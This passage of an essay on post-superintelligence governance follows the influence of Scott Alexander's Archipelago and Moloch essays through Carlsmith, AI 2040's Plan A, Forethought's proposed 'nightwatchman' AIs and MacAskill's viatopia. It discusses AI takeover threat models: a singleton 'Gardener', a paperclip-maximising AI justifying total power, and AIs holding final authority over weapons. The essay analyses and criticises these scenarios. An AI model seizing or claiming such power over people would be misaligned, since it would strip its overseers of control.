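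Technology that can design minds would make it even harder for UniGov to stay neutral. The right to leave protects the daughter because she may come to want something her parents never intended. A community that could edit its children's minds might produce people who would attend the UniGov class and never want to leave. To prevent this, UniGov would need rules about which minds a community may create. Whatever rules it chose, it would be taking a side, because some communities would regard a child designed to be obedient as virtuous and others would regard her as a victim.

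UniGov therefore can't meet Alexander's standard, but it could still interfere much less than a maximiser would. Religious freedom isn't perfectly neutral either, because it stops people whose religion requires them to suppress other religions, but Catholics and Protestants can both live under it. A government that overruled communities only on matters of harm, children and new minds would leave room for a great many ways of life.

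### Stalin and Moloch

Nobody could make an unbeatable government keep to those limits. Alexander saw this danger in 2014, when he weighed the risk of a dictator like Stalin against the traps people fall into without a central authority.

In "Moloch and Stalin", a section of his essay series on otherness and control, Carlsmith argues that Alexander still ends up choosing between the two, because he is willing to take a substantial risk of Stalin if a Gardener is the only way to save human values. Carlsmith shares the fear of misaligned AI and has some sympathy with the outlook he criticises, but thinks it has uncomfortable implications.

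Someone who doesn't trust nature, markets or intelligence to produce good results will want a being with good values to control the future, which in practice means one that shares their own values. But anyone can reason this way, whatever they value. An AI that wanted paper clips could use the same argument to justify taking over the universe. People who accept the argument can object to the AI's values but not to its pursuit of total power, and the AI could object to their values in the same way.

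The argument also weakens a common reason for letting somebody else rule, which is that they are wiser than you. Carlsmith's example is Abraham Lincoln, whom you might prefer to yourself as president. If technology could make you both as wise as possible, you would differ mainly in your values, and you would probably trust your own more. So everyone who expects such technology has some reason to want the Gardener's job for themselves or for someone very like them.

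Carlsmith thinks societies have good reasons to be suspicious of people who seek power, even those who say they mean well. This suspicion comes partly from long experience of oppression, corruption and self-deception, as do pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances. A theory in which agents with different goals just compete for resources leaves out the lessons of that experience. The founders of Christiantopia could reasonably fear a Gardener even if its designers sincerely wished them well.

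Carlsmith also questions whether competition makes a single ruler necessary. He notes that Yudkowsky, who is at least as worried about AI as Alexander, generally seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If that is right, several superintelligences could make and keep agreements that people can't, and might not need a ruler above them. Carlsmith does support some control. He thinks the law should forbid people to build bioweapons in their basements, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should accept similar limits on it.

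Alexander could reply that people may not be able to leave the Gardener's position empty. If the first superintelligence ends up far ahead of everyone else, as he expected in 2014, people can influence only what it values, and anyone who abstains out of scruples about power would leave that decision to people without them. This is a good reply if he was right about the lead, but it gives no reason to create a single ruler if several systems stay roughly level.

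Alexander could also propose to give the Gardener only UniGov's limited job and write pluralism and individual rights into its rules. That would answer much of Carlsmith's concern for other ways of life. But checks and balances work only if somebody can resist a ruler who breaks the rules, and nobody could resist the Gardener, so its designers would have to get the rules right before they switched it on. The alternative is to prevent any one system from getting so far ahead that nobody can resist it.

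### Alexander's position in 2026

In July 2026 Alexander endorsed a plan to do that. The plan, called Plan A, appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

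Alexander explained his part in Plan A in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, listed him as a co-author. He wrote some of Plan A too, but less than before, and he and the group decided not to list him, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely. Speaking only for himself, he writes that Plan A "feels like our best hope to do something actually good".

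In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They set a common ceiling on AI capabilities, and later raise it for both countries together. Companies in many countries keep developing AI under this ceiling, and people everywhere can use the results. Other governments have little real say, but take part in return for a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses once AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and uses these AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

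The governments also watch one another's economic growth, which UniGov had no power to restrain. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, and America could easily crush its rival. The governments therefore allow AI-assisted growth only in special zones that they all monitor. These zones are a milder version of the fields that surrounded the homelands in Alexander's game.

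People would not have to agree on a single set of values for AI. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs to settle their conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". This would give Christiantopia some protection if it had its own AIs and something to bargain with. It would protect the daughter less, since an AI with her parents' values would not bargain for her. And if people can't understand the bargaining, they will struggle to tell whether their own AI has served them well.

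Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are trustworthy, people hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The AIs have the final say over things like nuclear missiles, while human leaders still decide policy. If somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles for no reason, an AI would refuse.

This is much like the division between UniGov and the communities, and somebody would again have to decide where one layer ends. An AI that is supposed to prevent coups can easily recognise one when soldiers storm a parliament, but not when two candidates both claim to have won an election. Alexander also doesn't mention a right to leave one's country, so a daughter living under a peaceful but repressive government would have no embassy to go to.

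Under Plan A, governments deliberately keep several AIs advancing together, a situation Alexander dreaded in 2014. The AI Futures Project argues that if one company reached advanced AI first, a tiny group of people could take over the world, even if the AIs were obedient. Alexander now expects an uncontrolled race to end in "oligarchy or extinction", which brings him closer to Carlsmith's worry about who holds power.

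But he is still pessimistic about coordination. He points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they lapsed, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He expects an agreement on AI to fall apart eventually too, so he wants people to use the time it gives them to develop AIs that can take over the final decisions. He still wants an authority that no human leader can overrule, but now wants people to reach it through a treaty, after years of work with weaker AIs.

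### Sharing out the galaxies

The plan's epilogue extends to a future when people settle other galaxies. Alexander writes that the team cut this part from the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. He says he will try to write more about it himself.

Under the scheme described in *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, people would receive claims on resources in space, which they could sell, and universal rights would apply everywhere. One reader of *AI 2040* put each person's expected share at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Archipelago needs empty land, which Earth no longer has, and this scheme would provide it.

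The critic agrees with the universal rights but objects to letting people sell their claims. Those who are rich when AI arrives could buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever. A person's lifespan would eventually depend on how much usable energy they owned, so someone with a thousand galaxies would live roughly a thousand times longer than someone with one. The critic compares the scheme to privatisation in Russia after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies but sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. Another reader doubted that the rich could buy up so many claims, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

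The critic suggested banning such sales, or giving out only the space within 1,000 light-years now and allocating each shell of space beyond that through a later competition or civic process. A commenter replied that people could clone themselves to win the later rounds. The critic answered that clones could count as one person. Somebody would then have to decide which minds are separate people, and there is no neutral principle for deciding that.

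Readers also disagreed about how far tolerance should go. One didn't want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists. The reply was that the obvious alternative is an all-out war over values, and that living and letting live has worked better than most other arrangements people have tried. Alexander had defended Archipelago in the same way. Another reader asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever, as each tried to look more loyal than the next. The plan's defenders expected this to be uncommon, and one suggested a universal rule against people making permanent commitments without some awareness of what they would give up.

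The epilogue's rules forbid slavery and torture. One defender said the scenario doesn't specify a right to leave, though people might add one, and that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Without such a rule, a right to leave might achieve little. If every child in Christiantopia grew up with an AI that kept her faithful, none of them would go to the embassy to ask to leave.

### A guard in every star system

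All this assumes that people could own galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence, and attributes that idea to a lack of imagination. Property rights would probably survive only if some power enforced them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes such a power, building on a suggestion in Plan A's supplement on governing space.

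Distance is the main difficulty. If one civilization conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and by then it would be too late to punish anyone. Forethought would therefore put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The nightwatchman would always be stronger than the colony the probe founded, and it would not let another probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It would enforce a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

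This is very close to a Gardener with UniGov's job, although Forethought doesn't present it that way. Forethought admits that the proposal carries serious risks. If the code is too broad and too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress for as long as the nightwatchmen last. If it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will evade it or rewrite it for their own purposes. A nightwatchman might also have to monitor every large factory in its system.

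A single bug could also be disastrous. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every system used the same design, there would be a 1% chance that all of them failed. Ten independent designs would almost certainly not all fail, but the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). One unguarded system might be enough to destroy everything within its reach.

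Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build AI that provably does only what its code requires, and says it would probably oppose the scheme if they can't. This condition answers Carlsmith's worry better than good intentions do, because the case for the ruler then depends on whether its limits will hold.

Even a nightwatchman that followed its code perfectly would do little for the daughter. The code contains no right to leave, and a colony could treat her very badly without causing suffering on an astronomical scale. If she did escape, reaching the next star might take years, even at close to the speed of light.

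## How far have the two essays shaped ideas of a good world after AI?

Forethought's nightwatchmen would do much the same job as UniGov, but Forethought may not have taken the idea from Alexander. In the earlier version of the Archipelago essay, Alexander writes that he came up with his role-playing game without knowing that Nozick and Yarvin had already proposed the same kind of world. Other people could likewise have come up with the idea without reading him. The best evidence of influence therefore comes from writers who name him as a source. Those who talk about Moloch or Elua have probably read him too, or read someone who has.

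### Writers who credit Archipelago

The most practical use of Archipelago is in organizing communities and has nothing to do with AI. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, argued on LessWrong that people who disagree about the norms of a loose community should form smaller groups with clear goals and leaders. They wouldn't need empty islands, because anyone who runs an event or a forum can set its rules, and a weekly meetup can try different rules each week. Arnold writes that he had the idea before it reminded him of Archipelago, so even here he took a model and a name from the essay more than the original idea.

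Arnold had already tried something similar. For one gathering, he asked people either to commit to coming or to stay away. The rule kept out a few conscientious people who couldn't promise, while others ignored it and came anyway. Forty-five people attended, but only after two months of promotion. When he later tried to organise an event with different norms, too few people were interested. This was a tiny experiment, but it fits what Alexander's readers told him about how much work a community takes.

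One commenter feared that splitting the community would weaken it. Another complained about an existing group whose members had more or less vanished from their friends' lives. Arnold hoped large public gatherings would do part of UniGov's job by bringing members of different groups together, but a gathering can't force a closed group to open up. Raemon's *Meta-tations on Moderation* (2018), subtitled "Towards Public Archipelago", then applied the Archipelago idea to LessWrong itself.

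Another LessWrong user did bring in AI, in a science-fiction novella inspired partly by Archipelago. An artificial general intelligence seizes all the available resources and lets humans use them, while fully respecting their autonomy. The author based the origin of this government on Yudkowsky's idea that AIs with different goals could merge those goals. Two equally strong AIs might avoid a war by building a single successor that gives equal weight to the goals of each. This gives Archipelago a government that no community can defeat, and nobody has to conquer the others to create it. But energy and matter would still be finite, and the novella explores how people might reach those limits.

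Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a similar arrangement in *Visualizing Utopia*. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a separate small world. One world is like today's but without disease, hunger or violence, and another offers constant pleasure. Anyone can design a new world and add a door.

Each person also chooses a rule for reconsidering. They could remember a pass code that takes them back to the waiting room at any time, or forget that the room exists and find themselves there again after ten years. The second rule would give even someone who never thought of leaving the chance to do so, which would help with a problem that Alexander's embassy doesn't solve. Karnofsky doesn't explain how it would work for children born behind one of the doors. He refers readers to a post on Archipelago in a footnote, so he knew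 the idea, though he may not have got his own from it.

### Elua as the name of a machine

Some later writers use the name Elua for the superintelligence itself rather than for the values it should serve. Tamsin Leake does this in the discussion under *everything is okay*, a utopian story on LessWrong. A LessWrong writer who uses the name for a benevolent AI almost certainly got it from Alexander.

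One reader asked what rules Leake's utopia would have about creating descendants. Leake had found children too hard to plan for and would allow only copies of existing people, though a more capable Elua might find a way to allow children. When the reader asked whether Elua would then stop many people from having families they badly wanted, Leake said yes, if none of the alternatives satisfied them. Elua would also prevent people from entering a sufficiently terrible existence, even by choice. UniGov would have to decide the same questions, but people whom Elua refused a child would have nowhere else to go.

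Another reader worried about people who alter their own minds and go mad, and suggested that everyone name a few trusted friends who could restore them from an earlier copy. Leake asked why people wouldn't just trust Elua. The reader answered that centralised systems with enormous power deserve distrust by default, and that people might have to live with an "almost Elua". Leake replied that a correctly aligned superintelligence would at least know how it might fail and would warn people. That is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone tell a correctly aligned superintelligence from one that is only almost aligned.

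An interview on the Effective Altruism Forum combines the two essays more directly. An Astral Codex Ten grant for hopeful stories about AI prompted its publication. The interviewee wants many utopias to flourish and sees a singleton as the only way to hold back Moloch forever. The singleton would protect cultures that devote their energy to things other than defense and expansion. It resembles a Gardener that enforces UniGov's rules.

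The interview also discusses who would get the original Jerusalem. Empty land can't solve this problem, because a perfect copy on another planet won't satisfy people who want this one. For Earth as a whole, the suggestion is to simulate a market, so that the people who love Earth most could stay by giving up much larger shares of space elsewhere. But some people would refuse any trade, and according to the interview, the overseeing system would sometimes have to override them.

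Others have used Alexander's gods to interpret things that already existed. In *The Importance of Murdering Gods*, a reader of a science-fiction series saw parallels between Elua and the Transcend, a power in that setting, and asked whether the Transcend came into being to defeat Moloch. The answer was that the credit belonged to the whole project of civilization, including businesses, markets and reputation networks. The question is good evidence that the essay had spread, but no evidence that it had shaped the fiction.

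### A near-consensus on meta-utopia?

Ramsahoye (2026) goes much further in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, claiming that meta-utopia has arguably become the closest thing to a consensus about what a good society after advanced AI would look like. The claim is based on a review of writing by rationalists, AI alignment researchers, students of progress, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. These communities share many of their readers and writers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else wants. Ramsahoye also traces the shared idea to Nozick rather than Alexander.

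Few writers have worked out how a world of many cultures would last, so Ramsahoye maps the possibilities with two variables. One is how well cultures preserve themselves by passing on their values to children and newcomers. The other is how open the borders between them are, both to people and to information. The extremes give four outcomes:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures preserve themselves well** | Enclosure: every society seals itself off, and nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: people and ideas move around, but cultures stay distinct |
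| **Cultures preserve themselves badly** | Collapse: cultures lose their character, and no outside influence revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the rest |

A set of ideas might take over without force because it was better at spreading, much as the rats who gave up art replaced those who didn't. Or everyone might freely adopt one attractive vision of the good life and never find out what the alternatives could have become. The map doesn't represent this danger well because it gives each civilization a single overall score for how well its cultures preserve themselves. A takeover is most likely when one culture preserves itself very well and the others don't, and an average hides that difference.

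Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of the paper, calls its main difficulty the Symmetry Problem. A community can defend itself against a dominant culture by closing its borders and filtering what its members see. But these measures also trap the members, suppress dissent and keep the community from discovering its mistakes. An authority like UniGov could impose them, or communities could adopt them one after another because those without defences kept losing. If there is a solution, Aggarwal thinks it is a defence that keeps out some influences and lets others through.

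Archipelago already contains a rough version of such a defence, because UniGov lets Christiantopia block foreign television but doesn't let it stop the daughter from leaving. Her one UniGov class may not be enough to counter everything else she hears, though, and AI would make the imbalance worse. Ramsahoye imagines AI screening every message that crosses a border and, in the extreme, states designing their citizens never to want to leave.

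Ramsahoye would guarantee the right to enter a community as well as the right to leave one. Lesbiantopia could then no longer turn the daughter away, but it also couldn't turn away a large number of newcomers who disliked how its residents lived. The rule that protects her would therefore make it harder for the community to keep its way of life. Ramsahoye also wants the system to restrain cultures that try to convert everyone. If defences against their ideas failed, the other cultures might have to exclude or even eliminate them. Somebody would have to decide which cultures these were, and they could include any religion that sends out missionaries.

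Ramsahoye recommends the Internet Government, an early-stage project of the Society Library, for dealings between cultures, and calls it a variation of Alexander's UniGov. People would submit arguments, and the system would represent points of view instead of counting votes. AI agents could speak for each culture in a kind of parliament. The resemblance to UniGov is fairly loose, since UniGov mainly enforces a few rules, while the Internet Government would look for compromises. The daughter needs somebody who can make Christiantopia let her go, and a parliament can't do that unless something else enforces its decisions.

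Alexander therefore had a small influence on the paper. Its ideal came from Nozick, and most of its framework came from an essay by Robin Hanson about the inside, the walls and the surroundings of a utopia.

### Similar views from other sources

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) uses "viatopia" to mean a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and aims for it. He thinks every generation has been wrong about the ideal society and that we should expect to be wrong again. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would create many huge problems at once and people would need some way to choose between them.

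MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose future has an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of ending up worth nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. The definition alone allows a high risk of disaster, but MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes wealth, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and keeping many futures possible.

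In a footnote, MacAskill mentions Nozick's meta-utopia as one possible form of viatopia and calls Archipelago "similar". He says the same about his own earlier idea of a "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. So he cites Alexander for a parallel rather than as a source. The right to leave also serves a different purpose in MacAskill's exploratory world, where the daughter's departure would count slightly against Christiantopia, than in Archipelago, where Christiantopia and Lesbiantopia can exist side by side forever. Her departure would be poor evidence if, as Alexander suspected, most people stay where they are because of friends, family and jobs.

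*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, sorts visions of the future into five overlapping groups. It separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a process for producing good results. One destination is a bargain in which humans accept a fixed share of the universe from more powerful AIs. Liberal pluralism, in which nobody may impose a utopia on anyone else and everyone may leave, is a process. Archipelago clearly belongs with liberal pluralism. The survey's discussion names neither Alexander nor Nozick, though the survey also links to other readings.

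The survey's author prefers liberal pluralism, partly because nobody could check a claim to have found the correct values. Waiting loses time, whereas spreading the wrong values across the universe might be irreversible. But some authority has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can have a right to leave that authority. A permanent rule against permanent rules would also contradict itself. The author suggests a framework that, like a constitution, is very hard but not impossible to change. This seems better than fixing UniGov's rules forever, but it would only help if the ruler couldn't ignore the framework.

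Google DeepMind researchers have reached a related position by another route. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) picture society as a patchwork quilt and object to the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics with enough time and information. They compare the assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that if people may disagree forever, researchers should ask how people can live together instead of looking for a single set of human values to give AI.

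Under the four principles, AI systems should take account of their surroundings, let communities shape the norms they follow, keep adapting, and answer to many overlapping authorities instead of one. This suits a world without empty islands better than Archipelago does. When a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, for example, neither side has to move away, and courts and habits of compromise have to settle the matter. But none of the principles gives the daughter a way out of a community whose norms she can't bear.

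Leibo and colleagues took the image of the quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, and its similarity to the name of Yarvin's Patchwork is a coincidence. They cite Alexander's 2018 post "Conflict vs. Mistake" but neither of the 2014 essays. They borrow his term "mistake theory" for a belief they reject, that disagreements are errors that better thinking would correct, but their own proposal came from other sources.

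### Older sources and common readers

The Gardener has a clear predecessor too. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Yudkowsky proposed a "Friendly AI" that would improve itself, effectively take over the world, stop anyone else's dangerous AI, and then create a utopia based on human values. In 2004, ten years before Alexander wrote about Moloch, Yudkowsky had described how such an AI might choose its aims. A later writer's similar proposal could therefore come from Yudkowsky, Bostrom, or Alexander's retelling of their ideas.

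Yudkowsky's version also includes a procedure for handling disagreement, which Alexander's essay lacks. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where people strongly agreed in those wishes, and would need less agreement to refrain from acting. If people would still disagree about the casinos in Las Vegas under those conditions, the AI would presumably leave the casinos open.

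Pluralism has several sources as well, but fewer independent supporters than a list of papers suggests. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* discusses another DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, as part of a wider move towards pluralism. Sébastien Krier and Simon Osindero worked on both that paper and the quilt paper. By its own account, the Effective Altruism Forum survey covers visions that come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism and analytic philosophy. Many people in circles this small will have read Alexander and the people he learned from, whether or not they cite him.

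People might keep inventing meta-utopias simply because they notice that people agree on the basics but dislike one another's complete visions. That is a good reason to propose a framework that secures the basics and leaves the rest open. When Karnofsky asked people to rate descriptions of fictional utopias on a five-point scale, no description averaged as high as 4, but single features, such as nobody going hungry or the absence of violent conflict, averaged 4.5 or more. The survey didn't measure whether anyone had read Alexander, but it makes independent invention easier to believe.

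The name "Moloch" has probably spread further than either ideal, because even people who reject Alexander's conclusion use it. Carlsmith quotes "Meditations on Moloch" to criticise it. *The Myth of Moloch* calls Moloch a false god and argues that the promise of AI lies in strengthening human creativity and empathy, not in centralised control. Neither writer wants the Gardener that Alexander called for.

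Counting citations would also miss Alexander's unlisted part in writing Plan A.
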